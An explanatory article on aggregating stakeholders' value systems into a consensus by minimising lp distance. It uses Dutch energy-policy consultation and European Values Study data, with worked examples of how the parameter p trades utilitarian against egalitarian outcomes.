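# Computing a consensus value system by minimising ℓp distance

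## What a consensus value system is and how a distance defines it

A consensus value system is one set of values, judgements and priorities that represents the differing value systems of a group. Public bodies need something like it when they must make a single decision for many people, as do designers of AI systems that serve people who disagree about what is right. One method treats each person's value system as a list of numbers and searches for the list closest to all of them. The result depends heavily on how the decision-maker defines "closest". The consensus sits with the majority under one definition and halfway between the two most extreme people in the group under another.

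In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents what they found important for future decisions on energy policy. In this consultation, a Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), residents spread 100 points over six options, such as the municipality taking the lead, inhabitants doing it themselves or the market deciding, and wrote down their reasons. From the points the council could learn which options people liked. But two residents can back the same option for unrelated reasons, one because it keeps costs down and the other because it leaves people in charge of their own energy. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio et al., 2024) uses 795 value systems from this consultation, one per participant. A council cannot apply 795 value systems to one decision, so it needs a single value system whose origin it can explain.

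### The four parts of a value system

A value system, as Lera-Leri and colleagues define it, has four parts:

1. a set of values that bear on the matter at hand, such as cost-effectiveness, self-determination or the preservation of nature and landscape;
2. a set of alternatives, meaning the actions or policy options open to choice;
3. a value interpretation, which records how far the person thinks each alternative promotes or demotes each value;
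4. value preferences, which record which values matter more to that person.

Many earlier formal models used only a ranking of values, which does not specify which actions promote each value. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) give the example of respect at a funeral. Wearing black promotes respect in Western cultures, while Asian cultures may favour white, so two mourners can both rank respect first and still dress differently. The ranking can also change with context. Somebody who normally values freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. The definition therefore includes the alternatives.

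The 2022 definition had only three parts and left the alternatives implicit. It also recorded two numbers for each judgement, one for performing an action and one for not performing it. The 2022 paper used data from the European Values Study (EVS), which had no questions about not performing an action, so the researchers reversed the sign of the first number to get the second. The 2024 definition drops the second number.

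Both papers assume that everyone shares the same list of values and the same alternatives. People disagree only about the value interpretation and the value preferences. The method computes a consensus on each separately, so the decision-maker can define "closest" differently for each.

### Residuals and the distance

Each number in a value system is called an entry. One entry might be the position of cooperation in a person's ranking, and another might be that person's judgement of how far an option promotes cost-effectiveness. A residual is the absolute difference between a person's entry and the corresponding entry in the consensus. If the consensus puts cooperation at 2.5, the residual is 1.5 for both a resident who ranks it fourth and a neighbour who ranks it first.

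Some stakeholders may count for more than others. An influence weight is the number that fixes how much one stakeholder counts. For the Dutch residents every influence weight was 1, while for the countries in the EVS the researchers also tried weights in proportion to population. (An influence weight belongs to a person or a country. A value weight, which comes up later, belongs to a value: it is the share of importance that somebody gives to it.)

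The ℓp distance combines all the residuals into one number. Pick a number p, at least 1. Raise every residual to the power p, multiply it by the influence weight of the person it belongs to, add everything up, and take the p-th root of the total. For one entry, with answers a₁ to aₙ, influence weights w₁ to wₙ and a candidate consensus x, that is

(w₁|a₁ − x|ᵖ + … + wₙ|aₙ − x|ᵖ)^(1/p),

and the full formula adds the same kind of term for every other entry. The consensus is whichever candidate makes the result smallest. The root has no effect on which candidate wins; it only brings the total back to the units of the original answers. At p = ∞ the recipe reduces to something simpler, because the largest residual swamps all the others: the distance is the largest residual, and the influence weights drop out.

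For any finite p, the terms add, so the best candidate for one entry does not depend on the other entries. We can therefore see how the method behaves by looking at a single entry.

### One entry by hand

Suppose five residents judge how far one option promotes one value, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). They answer 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and each has an influence weight of 1. Three candidates for the consensus are the median (the middle answer), the mean, and the midrange (halfway between the lowest and highest answers).

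| Candidate | Sum of residuals (p = 1) | Sum of squared residuals (p = 2) | Largest residual (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, the median | **1.20** | 0.700 | 0.80 |
| 0.32, the mean | 1.36 | **0.628** | 0.68 |
| 0.5, the midrange | 1.90 | 0.790 | **0.50** |

Each figure in bold is the smallest in its column, and no other candidate gives a smaller one. So the consensus of the same five answers is 0.2, 0.32 or 0.5, depending on p.

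At p = 1, moving the candidate 0.01 towards a person's answer cuts that person's residual by 0.01, however far away the answer is. Each answer therefore has an equal effect, and the best candidate is the median, where the effects of the answers below and above cancel. The median would stay at 0.2 whether the fifth resident answered 0.4 or 1.

At p = 2 each answer's pull is proportional to its residual. At the mean, the four low answers pull down with a combined 0.32 + 0.22 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.68, which balances the fifth resident's upward pull of 0.68. At p = 3 the pull grows with the square of the residual, and the balance point shifts to about 0.42. By p = 10 it is about 0.496. At p = ∞ only the two outermost answers affect the consensus, and the three residents in between could answer anything from 0 to 1 without changing it.

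The choice of p matters here because the fifth resident is an outlier. If that resident's answer were 0.4 instead of 1, the median, the mean and the midrange would all equal 0.2. When answers lie symmetrically around a centre, every p gives the same consensus, so the choice matters only to the extent that opinion is lopsided. Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate the lopsided case in two dimensions, with invented judgements from 25 people on two objects. Most of the judgements form a cluster, and a few lie far away from it. The consensus is in the middle of the cluster at p = 1 and moves towards the few as p rises.

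Nobody in the five-person example answered 0.5, and the nearest answer is 0.2 away. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) raises this as a general problem with averaging value interpretations. A point between people's views is a fair summary when they differ slightly, but when they hold opposite views (the paper's example is whether security means gun control or owning a gun), the consensus may be a view that no one shares. The paper suggests reconciling the definitions first, or computing separate consensuses for groups of like-minded people.

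### Why "utilitarian" and "egalitarian"

*Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016) derives three principles from social choice theory as special cases of minimising one distance. Two of them correspond to the ends of the range of p. At p = 1 the consensus minimises total disagreement, which matches Bentham's aim of the greatest total welfare, so the literature calls it utilitarian. At p = ∞ it minimises the disagreement of whoever is farthest from it, which matches Rawls's concern for the worst-off member of society, so the literature calls it egalitarian. The third, the Marxian principle of equity, is not used in the work on value systems because it often imposes so many constraints that no solution exists.

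Abia Alonso and colleagues give practical examples of when to use different values of p. A city could reasonably use p = 1 for its participatory budget, where residents vote on how to spend public money, if turnout is high and representative. They recommend p = ∞ for a decision about replacing stairs with ramps, because few people have restricted mobility but the decision matters greatly to them. Values in between could partly correct for low turnout among poorer residents.

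The names are a little misleading, because Bentham's sum adds up people's welfare, whereas this one adds up gaps between numbers. A resident whose judgement lies 0.8 from the consensus did not get the answer they favoured, but may or may not be worse off as a result. The "worst-off" person at p = ∞ is the one whose answer is furthest from the consensus. That could be a wheelchair user whom everyone else has overlooked, but it could equally be someone with an eccentric opinion and nothing at stake. The ramp example works only if the people who need the ramps are also those with the outlying answers.

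### Where the method comes from

Yu (1973) introduced the parameter p to group decision theory in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*. Each person in the group has a utility function, and the utopia point is where everyone gets their own best outcome simultaneously. Usually no available decision reaches it. The group regret is the distance between a decision's outcome and the utopia point, and Yu studied the decisions that minimise this regret under a class of distances.

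Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, linked p = 1 to simple majority rule and p = ∞ to the minimax criterion, which makes the largest individual regret as small as possible. They interpreted p as a balance between the two, because raising p lowers both total utility and the largest regret. This result holds for two people under mild conditions, but a 1976 follow-up, *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, uses an example to show that it is almost impossible to extend to larger groups. By definition, p = 1 still minimises total regret and p = ∞ still minimises the largest regret, but a steady trade-off between them has to be checked on the data.

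Yu and Leitmann also warned that the answer depends on scale, because stretching one person's utility scale has the same effect as raising that person's weight. This also applies to value systems, since a residual of 1 on a five-place ranking represents a different amount of disagreement from a residual of 1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Yu measured distance to an ideal, whereas measuring distance to people's own answers comes from separate work on rankings. Cook and Seiford (1978), in *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation*, laid down axioms for a distance between two rankings, proved that only one distance satisfies them, and took the median ranking as the consensus. In *On the Borda-Kendall Consensus Method for Priority Ranking Problems* (1982), they proposed a "minimum variance" ranking, the counterpart for squared distances. When there are no ties, it gives the same result as the much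 older Borda-Kendall method, which averages the ranks. Critics objected that rank positions are not really quantities that can be subtracted. Cook, Kress and Seiford partly answered this objection in *A general framework for distance-based consensus in ordinal ranking models* (1997) by attaching a worth to each rank and showing that the resulting ℓp models are equivalent to the conventional ones for every p from 1 upwards.

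González-Pachón and Romero joined the two lines of work. In *Distance-based consensus methods* (1999), they formulated the search for a consensus ranking as goal programming, which minimises deviations from targets. One version minimised the weighted total disagreement, a second minimised the largest disagreement, and a third covered both as special cases. In *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (2011), they adapted Yu's metric to pairwise comparisons, in which people compare two objects at a time, and looked for compromises between the majority and minority principles. The 2016 paper added the ethical reading. They defined their family of consensus functions for every p but could compute the consensus only at p = 1 and p = ∞. Linear programming handles both cases, while most values in between make the problem non-linear.

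Lera-Leri and colleagues removed that restriction in 2022. They applied the family to value systems, including judgements of actions, and showed that finding the consensus is an ℓp-regression problem, which means choosing x to minimise the ℓp norm of Ax − b. An existing algorithm solves such problems for any p, so they could compute a consensus for every p between the two ends. They tried the method on value systems for 34 European countries.

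The 2024 extension made the alternatives an explicit part of the definition and generalised the mathematics from matrices to arrays with any number of dimensions. It also added the Dutch consultation as a second case and analysed how the spread of the residuals changes with p. As of August 2025, Abia Alonso and colleagues knew of no other published method for aggregating value systems. They pointed out that the method's inventors had not studied its ethical properties or described the uses it suits best.

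### The order of the work

A council using the method first encodes its residents' answers as numbers, on scales where subtracting one answer from another makes sense. It then writes the objective, which specifies whose residuals are summed and with what influence weights, and solves the problem for several values of p. The solutions are decimals, and an ordinary ranking has no position 2.5, so the council has to convert them into a valid ranking or a valid set of value weights. It can then compare these results to choose p, and check the consensus against the residents' answers.

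## Turning stakeholders' answers into comparable numbers

The size of a residual depends on the scale used for the answers. Suppose one resident ranks cooperation first among five values and another ranks it third, two places apart. If they had instead divided 100% of importance among the five values, they might have nearly agreed, giving cooperation 22% and 19%, or differed widely, giving it 60% and 10%. The choice of scale therefore partly determines the result before p is chosen.

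### Recording preferences

The simplest number to record for each value is its rank. Subtracting ranks treats the step from first to second as equal to the step from fourth to fifth, although many people care a good deal about their top value and hardly distinguish the bottom two. The worths that Cook, Kress and Seiford attached to ranks would allow unequal steps, but somebody would have to choose them.

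Ties also need a rule. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, give tied values the best position they share, so a resident who is indifferent between all five values puts them all at 1 and pulls every consensus position towards the top. If tied values took their average position instead, the same resident would put them all at 3. The rule matters in the Dutch data, where the average positions that Lera-Leri and colleagues report add up to about 13.4, rather than the 15 that five untied positions would give.

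A pairwise grade compares two values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. For example, a person might prefer environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75. Unlike positions in a ranking, grades can show how strong a preference is, and a person who knows only the order can still answer 0 or 1. Grading takes more questions, since five values make ten pairs. It also assumes that the scale is evenly spaced, so moving from 0.5 to 0.6 counts the same as moving from 0.9 to 1, which is total preference.

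Value weights divide a fixed total of 1 among the values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each weight by a score for how well an alternative serves that value, then adds the results. A weight can therefore be interpreted only relative to the units of those scores. If an analyst doubles every score for cost-effectiveness, its weight must halve relative to the others to keep a person's choices the same. Two people's weights are comparable only if both people apply the same scores, which is one reason the paper assumes that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means.

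None of the three scales makes people's answers fully comparable. Untied rankings give everyone the same five positions, so a resident with mild preferences produces the same numbers as one with strong preferences. With grades, a cautious person's 0.6 may express the same feeling as an emphatic person's 0.9. An analyst could rescale everyone's answers to the same range, but that would also erase real differences in how much people care.

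### Recording judgements of the alternatives

The European data use a scale from −1 to 1 for value interpretations. A positive number means that an action promotes a value, a negative number means that it demotes the value, and zero is neutral. Using this scale assumes that a promotion of 0.5 is as far from neutral as a demotion of 0.5.

The Dutch data use only 1 and 0, to mark whether a person considers a value relevant to an option. The annotators recorded a value only where it supported a choice, so if a resident thinks that large wind farms would ruin the landscape, that view can't be recorded as −1. A 0 can mean either that the option has nothing to do with the landscape or that it would be terrible for the landscape.

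### Units and the largest residual

Because ranks and judgements have different units, combining them in one distance at p = ∞ can leave the judgements with no influence on the result. Suppose one resident ranks cooperation first and another ranks it fifth, and they judge one option at −1 and 1. The best consensus rank for cooperation is 3, with a largest residual of 2. The best consensus judgement is 0, with a largest residual of 1. But the joint maximum is 2 for any consensus judgement between −1 and 1, so minimising it doesn't favour 0 over the other values in that range.

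Suppose the residents' judgements stay the same, but the analyst records them on a scale from −3 to 3. The largest residual for the judgement is now at least 3, and only a consensus of 0 achieves this minimum. The ranking can now vary, with cooperation taking any value from 2 to 4 without raising the joint maximum.

This cannot happen at finite p if the entries can vary independently, because each entry then has its own best value regardless of its units. Both papers compute preferences and interpretations separately, which keeps ranks and judgements out of the same maximum. Rescaling everything to run from 0 to 1 would also remove the mismatch in units, but it would not show that a full-range disagreement about a ranking is as serious as one about a judgement.

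### Thirty-four countries from three survey questions

The fifth wave of the EVS has 59,438 respondents in 36 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. In their 2022 paper, Lera-Leri and colleagues built value systems for 34 countries from three of the survey's questions. They chose two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, parenthood by homosexual couples and divorce.

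The preferences come from a question about how important religion is in the respondent's life. The researchers split the answers into "important" and "not important" and used the share of citizens who answered "important" as the country's grade for religiosity over permissiveness. The remaining share became the grade for permissiveness over religiosity.

The judgements come from two other questions: whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and whether divorce can be justified. Answers from respondents who call religion important became the country's judgements under religiosity, and answers from the rest became its judgements under permissiveness. The paper describes this step only as correlating the answers with those about religion, and gives no formula for the scale from −1 to 1. Four of the 34 countries show the range:

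| Country | Grade for religiosity | Parenthood, under religiosity | Divorce, under religiosity | Parenthood, under permissiveness | Divorce, under permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Estonia | 0.26 | −0.52 | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.24 |
| Azerbaijan | 0.60 | −0.83 | −0.32 | −0.85 | −0.13 |
| Georgia | 0.94 | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.32 |

A share of people does not measure how strongly they hold a preference. If every citizen thought religion slightly more important than permissiveness, the share would be 1, which the scale defines as total preference. If half the citizens were devout and half were indifferent to religion, the share would be 0.5, which the scale defines as indifference, even though the devout half is not indifferent. Respondents are also not asked about permissiveness, so the encoding counts a person who finds religion important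 but personal freedom more important as favouring religiosity.

If each citizen's answer is 0 or 1, a country's share is the mean of its citizens' answers, so it is already a consensus at p = 2. When an analyst then aggregates the countries at p = ∞, the result protects the most unusual country but not the most unusual citizen, because a devout Dane's answer, for example, has already been averaged into Denmark's 0.24.

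The judgements are harder to defend. Denmark's 0.53 should mean that divorce promotes religiosity there, but the survey measured how far religious Danes accept divorce. Azerbaijan's numbers imply that parenthood by homosexual couples demotes permissiveness slightly more than it demotes religiosity. More likely, many Azerbaijanis who do not find religion important are not permissive either. The researchers considered secularism as the second value but chose permissiveness because it relates to sexual freedom, which the other two questions touch on. The exercise is best read as they present it, as a simplified illustration and not a finding about European values.

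The 2022 version assumes that not acting is the exact opposite of acting, which is ethically doubtful. Giving a kidney to a stranger may greatly promote generosity, for example, while keeping both kidneys hardly demotes it. However, the assumption doesn't change the calculated consensus on acting. Reversing the sign of everyone's answers keeps the gaps between them the same size, so each residual is counted twice. The numbers for not acting would matter only if a survey asked about it separately.

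### Residents' value systems from points and reasons

*1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente* (Spruit and Mouter, 2020) reports the results of the Dutch consultation. Researchers had to infer the value rankings from how participants spread their 100 points and what they wrote, because the consultation did not ask them to rank values.

The points alone could not show why a participant supported an option. TU Delft describes the market option as also obliging companies to involve residents, so someone could support it for the sake of cooperation. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, count 3,229 written reasons from 876 participants. Four annotators marked the words that expressed values and agreed on a list of 18 values. The researchers kept the five with at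 least 250 mentions.

Siebert and colleagues start with the same table of 0s and 1s for everyone. A value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the reasons given for that option mention it. The version below follows Liscio and colleagues, and its bottom row shows the points of the participant whom both they and Lera-Leri and colleagues use as an example.

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it | Market decides | Large-scale sites | Storage | Major supplier |
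|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Points* | *30* | *40* | *10* | *20* | *0* | *0* |

A value's score is the sum of the points given to the options for which it is relevant. Nature and landscape, for example, gets 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. The scores from highest to lowest are 100, 90, 80, 80 and 70, so leadership and cooperation are tied for third in the ranking.

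Scoring from points alone is flawed because cost-effectiveness, which is relevant to all six options, always scores 100 and comes first or ties for first, however participants spread their points. The table is also sensitive to the threshold. Only 17 reasons linked cooperation to large-scale sites, below the required 20, yet the 2022 estimation paper and the 2024 aggregation paper both have a 1 in that cell. With a 1 there, cooperation would also score 100 and tie for first.

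Three corrections then adapt the table and the ranking to each participant. They are based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that a person who values something treats it as a reason when deciding. A value that influenced someone's choice should therefore appear in their explanation.

1. The first correction compares a participant's reasons for different options. Suppose the participant above justified the municipality's lead by leadership and the residents' option by self-determination. The starting table marks both values as relevant to both options, so one explanation implies that leadership matters more and the other implies the reverse. The method resolves the clash by setting self-determination to 0 for the first option and leadership to 0 for the second.
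2. The second compares the reasons with the ranking so far. If a participant explains an option by one value while a value they did not mention ranks higher, the method sets the unmentioned value to 0 for that option. Lera-Leri and colleagues also change the mentioned value from 0 to 1 where necessary, whereas the published algorithm only ever changes 1s to 0s.
3. The third breaks ties. If two values have equal scores and the participant mentioned only one of them, that one moves ahead. In the papers' own example the participant mentions cooperation but not leadership, so cooperation takes third place and leadership fourth.

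Working through the supposed participant with two written reasons shows how much the corrections can change:

| Stage | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points alone | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| After the first correction | 100 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| After the second correction | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

The first correction lowers the only two values the participant mentioned. The second raises them to a tie for first place, which remains because the participant mentioned both. This fits the test results, in which the first correction on its own did slightly worse than points alone.

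In that test, two human evaluators read participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Liscio and colleagues report that where the evaluators agreed, the three corrections together matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as points alone did. But a ranking based only on how often a participant mentioned each value did nearly as well. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged. These were hard cases, because the researchers chose pairs on which the methods differed. Even so, a residual of one place in these rankings may reflect an estimation error rather than a disagreement between residents.

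It is less clear which relevance marks went into the aggregation. Liscio and colleagues report that corrected tables keep about 15.7 of the original 21 1s per person. The averages Lera-Leri and colleagues publish for their 795 residents imply only about 2.8 1s per person and closely follow how often people mentioned each value. A 1 in the aggregated data therefore seems to mean that the person mentioned the value for that option, which is a much stricter test than relevance.

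### Estimating value systems from text and behaviour

Few councils can pay annotators to read thousands of comments. Liscio and colleagues trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model from 2020, to label the values in them, and it reached an F1 score of 0.64. (F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds; 1 is perfect.) They then compared rankings using the Kemeny distance, which adds 2 for every reversed pair of values. Rankings based on the model's labels differed from those based on human labels by 1.88 on average, or about one reversed pair. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because the model had trained on the same comments. Still, rankings from points alone and from reasons alone were 8 apart for the same person, so whether a ranking uses points or reasons probably affects it more than whether a person or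 the model labels the comments.

Other researchers estimate value systems from what people do. The algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues learns from comparisons between sequences of actions. Each person scores one sequence against another as better (1), equal (0.5) or worse (0), both overall and for each value. The resulting value weights could be used directly in an ℓp distance. However, the algorithm learns a single value interpretation for the whole society, which leaves only preferences to aggregate, and it gives each cluster of like-minded people its own weights instead of computing one consensus.

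Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learn from demonstrations, in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network based on Shanghai's. They point out the well-known difficulty that many different reward functions (formulas that score actions) can explain the same behaviour. Two drivers who always take the same routes could therefore end up with different value weights, which an aggregation would count as a disagreement.

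### Missing answers and influence weights

The 2022 framework allows incomplete preference data. Because the distance is a sum, an analyst can leave out the term for any entry that somebody did not answer. Filling the gap with a middle value can shift the consensus toward that value. At p = 2, three residents whom the analyst enters at 0.5 by default influence the result as much as three who chose 0.5.

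The gaps in the Dutch data are harder to see. Participants could explain only the options to which they gave points, so a 0 may mean that a resident thought a value irrelevant or that they had no chance to mention it. The aggregation also includes no value system for 581 of the 1,376 participants. If people who write down their reasons hold different views from people who do not, the consensus will be biased towards those who do, whatever the value of p.

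Influence weights can partly correct this. A council that knows its participants' ages or neighbourhoods could give more weight to residents from groups that wrote less, as pollsters do.

In the European data, equal weights give each of the 34 countries 2.9% of the total, whereas population weights give Germany about 12% and Iceland about 0.05%. The choice depends on whom the consensus should represent. At p = 2, population weights give the share of all citizens who call religion important, while equal weights give the average of the national shares. At both p = 1 and p = 2, the value that comes first depends on which weights are used.

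Only the ratios between influence weights matter. Giving a stakeholder a weight of 2 has the same effect as entering them twice. The weights therefore have no effect at p = ∞, because a second copy of the same answers cannot change the largest residual.

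## Writing the objective: which distance, and summed over whom

Once the answers are numbers, the analyst has to state exactly what the consensus should make as small as possible. Lera-Leri and colleagues use one formula throughout. It belongs to the family of distances that *Aggregation of ordinal and cardinal preferences* (2008) proposed as a generator of compromise consensuses:

U_p = ( Σᵢ Σₕ wᵢ · |Tᵢ[h] − x[h]|ᵖ )^(1/p)

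- i runs over the n stakeholders, and wᵢ is the influence weight of stakeholder i.
- h runs over the m entries.
- Tᵢ[h] is the number that stakeholder i gave for entry h. These numbers are the data.
- x[h] is the consensus number for entry h. These are the unknowns.
- p is the parameter that sets how much large residuals count.

The original formula has a separate index for each dimension of the data, one for a ranking and two for a table of values against options. A table can be written as one long list, so a single index h is enough. The 2024 paper defines p as a whole number, while the 2022 paper allows any real number from 1 upwards. The wider definition is more useful because the European results change qualitatively somewhere between p = 2 and p = 3. When p is below 1, the formula is no longer a distance, and a single entry can have several separate best answers.

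The analyst minimises U_p twice, first using the value interpretations (30 judgements per resident in the Dutch consultation) to find a consensus interpretation, then using the value preferences (five rank positions per resident) to find consensus preferences. The two are handled separately mainly because the same p can affect them differently. Lera-Leri and colleagues found in 2022 that, with population weights, p = 2.5 gave European judgements closer to the p = ∞ consensus but preferences slightly closer to the p = 1 consensus.

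### The objective as a regression problem

Both minimisations are ℓp-regressions with a known matrix A and a known list of numbers b. At p = 2, they are ordinary least squares problems.

Move each influence weight inside the power: wᵢ · |r|ᵖ is the same number as |wᵢ^(1/p) · r|ᵖ. So U_p is the ℓp norm of a long list with one item, wᵢ^(1/p) · (x[h] − Tᵢ[h]), for every stakeholder and every entry. Now let I be the m × m identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, and stack n scaled copies of it:

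A = [ w₁^(1/p) · I ; … ; wₙ^(1/p) · I ], b = [ w₁^(1/p) · T₁ ; … ; wₙ^(1/p) · Tₙ ]

Then Ax − b is exactly that list, its ℓp norm is U_p, and the same x minimises both. ∎

In a small case with one entry and p = 2, two residents answer 0 and 1 with influence weights 4 and 1. A is the column (2, 1) and b is (0, 1), so the squared norm is (2x)² + (x − 1)². It is smallest at x = 0.2, the weighted mean of the two answers.

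The real matrices have many more rows than columns. In 2022 the European judgements gave a matrix of 272 rows and 8 columns, with one row for each combination of 34 countries, two values, two actions, and acting or not acting. The Dutch judgements give 23,850 rows and 30 columns. Each row contains a single non-zero number, so the regression is unusually simple. The theorem mainly changes the notation, and we learn little about values from it.

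### Each entry on its own

Because every row of A involves only one unknown, the sum inside U_p splits into m separate sums, one per entry. The sum for entry h is Σᵢ wᵢ · |Tᵢ[h] − x[h]|ᵖ. If p is finite and there are no extra constraints on x, the analyst can solve for each entry separately, so the 30 Dutch judgements become 30 one-dimensional problems.

This makes the computation easy and the result stable. If the council adds a seventh option, the consensus on the other six does not change.

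It also means the method ignores how one person's answers relate to each other. If all influence weights are equal, shuffling the answers to each question among the residents doesn't change the consensus, even though every resident ends up with a random mixture of other people's views. So a town with two coherent camps can produce the same value system as a town with none.

At p = ∞ the splitting argument fails for the European judgements alone, just as it did when ranks and judgements shared one maximum. For divorce under permissiveness, the consensus at p = ∞ is 0.234 in the 2022 paper and 0.159 in the 2024 paper, and both are right up to rounding. The countries differ most over parenthood by homosexual couples under permissiveness, where Iceland's 0.70 and Azerbaijan's −0.85 are 1.55 apart, so the largest residual cannot fall below 0.775. On divorce under permissiveness, the judgements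 range only from Armenia's −0.45 to Sweden's 0.76. Any consensus from about −0.02 to 0.33 keeps those residuals under 0.775, so all values in that range are equally good in the joint problem. The 2024 figure is close to the midrange, 0.155, which an analyst gets by minimising the largest residual for each entry separately. That is the sensible convention, and the rest of this section uses it.

### Why influence weights vanish at p = ∞

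Let R be the largest residual, w the influence weight of the stakeholder it belongs to, and W the total of all the influence weights. The sum inside U_p lies between w · Rᵖ and m · W · Rᵖ, so its p-th root, U_p, lies between w^(1/p) · R and (mW)^(1/p) · R. The p-th root of any fixed positive number tends to 1 as p grows, so both bounds tend to R. U_p therefore tends to R too, whatever the influence weights are.

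The effect of population weights shrinks quickly as p grows. Germany's weight is about 240 times Iceland's, and in the matrix A the factor that multiplies a German residual is 240 times the Icelandic one at p = 1, about 15 times at p = 2, 1.7 times at p = 10 and 1.06 times at p = 100. The published consensus grade for religiosity over permissiveness also depends less on the weights as p grows. The grades under equal and population weights differ by 0.060 at p = 1, 0.040 at p = 2 and 0.027 at p = 3, and both are 0.580 at p = ∞.

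A weight of zero is the exception, since its p-th root is zero for every p. So at p = ∞, the only remaining decision about influence is whom to include. A respondent whom the council wanted to count as a thousandth of a vote counts fully if included.

An analyst who wants the weights to affect the result even at p = ∞ can multiply each residual by its weight before raising it to the power p. At p = ∞ the objective is then the largest weighted residual. If two residents answer 0 and 1 and the first has a weight of 2, the consensus is 1/3, compared with 1/2 without weights. However, the weights have a less natural meaning at finite p above 1. At p = 2, for example, a weight of 2 is equivalent to four copies of the same person rather than two.

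### Entries or people

The double sum in U_p pools all the residuals without grouping them by person. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the consensus at p = ∞ as best for the "worst-off member of the society", but their formula takes the maximum over people and entries at once, so it protects whoever is furthest from the consensus on any single entry. If one resident is 0.4 away from the consensus on all 30 judgements, 12 in total, and another is 0.5 away on one judgement and agrees on the other 29, the maximum depends only on the second.

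Three residents are enough to show the difference. Each judges three options under one value, and each thinks that a different option serves it, so their answers are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Abia Alonso (2025), in a master's thesis on value aggregation, uses the same three lists as value weights, to show that medians and midranges need not add up to 1. Read as judgements, they raise a different problem. Each candidate below treats the three residents alike, so one figure serves for all of them:

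| Candidate consensus | Largest residual | Sum of residuals | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | **0.5** | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.67 | 1.33 | **0.82** |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | **1** | 1 |

At p = ∞ the method gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the midrange of every entry. Each resident is then at a total distance of 1.5, compared with 1 from (0, 0, 0). If people care about total disagreement, the consensus meant to protect the worst-off is worse for everybody. The same problem appears on a larger scale in the Dutch judgements, where all 30 become 0.5 at p = ∞. Every resident is then at a total distance of 15, compared with an average of roughly 2.8 from a table of zeros.

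By straight-line distance, shown in the last column, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) does better than (0, 0, 0), and the mean does better than both. The ranking therefore depends on how the analyst measures one person's whole distance from the consensus. That choice is implicit in U_p, so this result should be read with caution.

The person-level alternative does make it openly. First measure each person's whole distance Dᵢ from the candidate consensus, by whatever rule seems right. Then combine people:

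( Σᵢ wᵢ · Dᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

Abia Alonso and colleagues write the aggregation of value systems in this form, without influence weights, and leave the choice of Dᵢ open. If Dᵢ is itself an ℓp distance with the same p, the formula becomes U_p again. The example went wrong because p in U_p sets both how much the person furthest away counts relative to other people and how much a person's worst entry counts relative to that person's other entries. A council that raises p to protect a minority of residents also decides, probably without meaning to, that a resident's 29 small disagreements matter less than one large one.

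Separating the two choices gives these combinations:

| One person's distance | Add over people (p = 1) | Take the largest over people (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of residuals | Median of each entry; linear programme | Smallest possible total disagreement for the person furthest away; linear programme |
| Straight-line distance | Geometric median | Centre of the smallest enclosing ball |
| Largest residual | Smallest sum of people's worst residuals; linear programme | Midrange of each entry; linear programme |

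A linear programme minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The analyst can write sums and maxima of absolute values in this form by adding a variable for each residual or each maximum, so the four corners of the table are linear programmes. The middle row is not linear, but it is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone. The smallest enclosing ball contains all the stakeholders' answers, and its centre minimises the straight-line distance to the person furthest away.

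The top right cell is the natural choice for a council that wants to look after the resident who disagrees most overall. In the three-person example it gives (0, 0, 0). But the entries can no longer be computed separately, so a new option can change who is furthest away and shift the consensus on the old ones. Missing answers are also a problem, because a resident who skipped half the questions has fewer residuals to add up and looks close to any consensus. The analyst should therefore compare averages per answered entry.

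The two approaches are the same when there is only one entry, as with the European preferences, where one grade determines the other. The choice between them matters for the European judgements and for both parts of the Dutch data.

### Whether distance measures welfare

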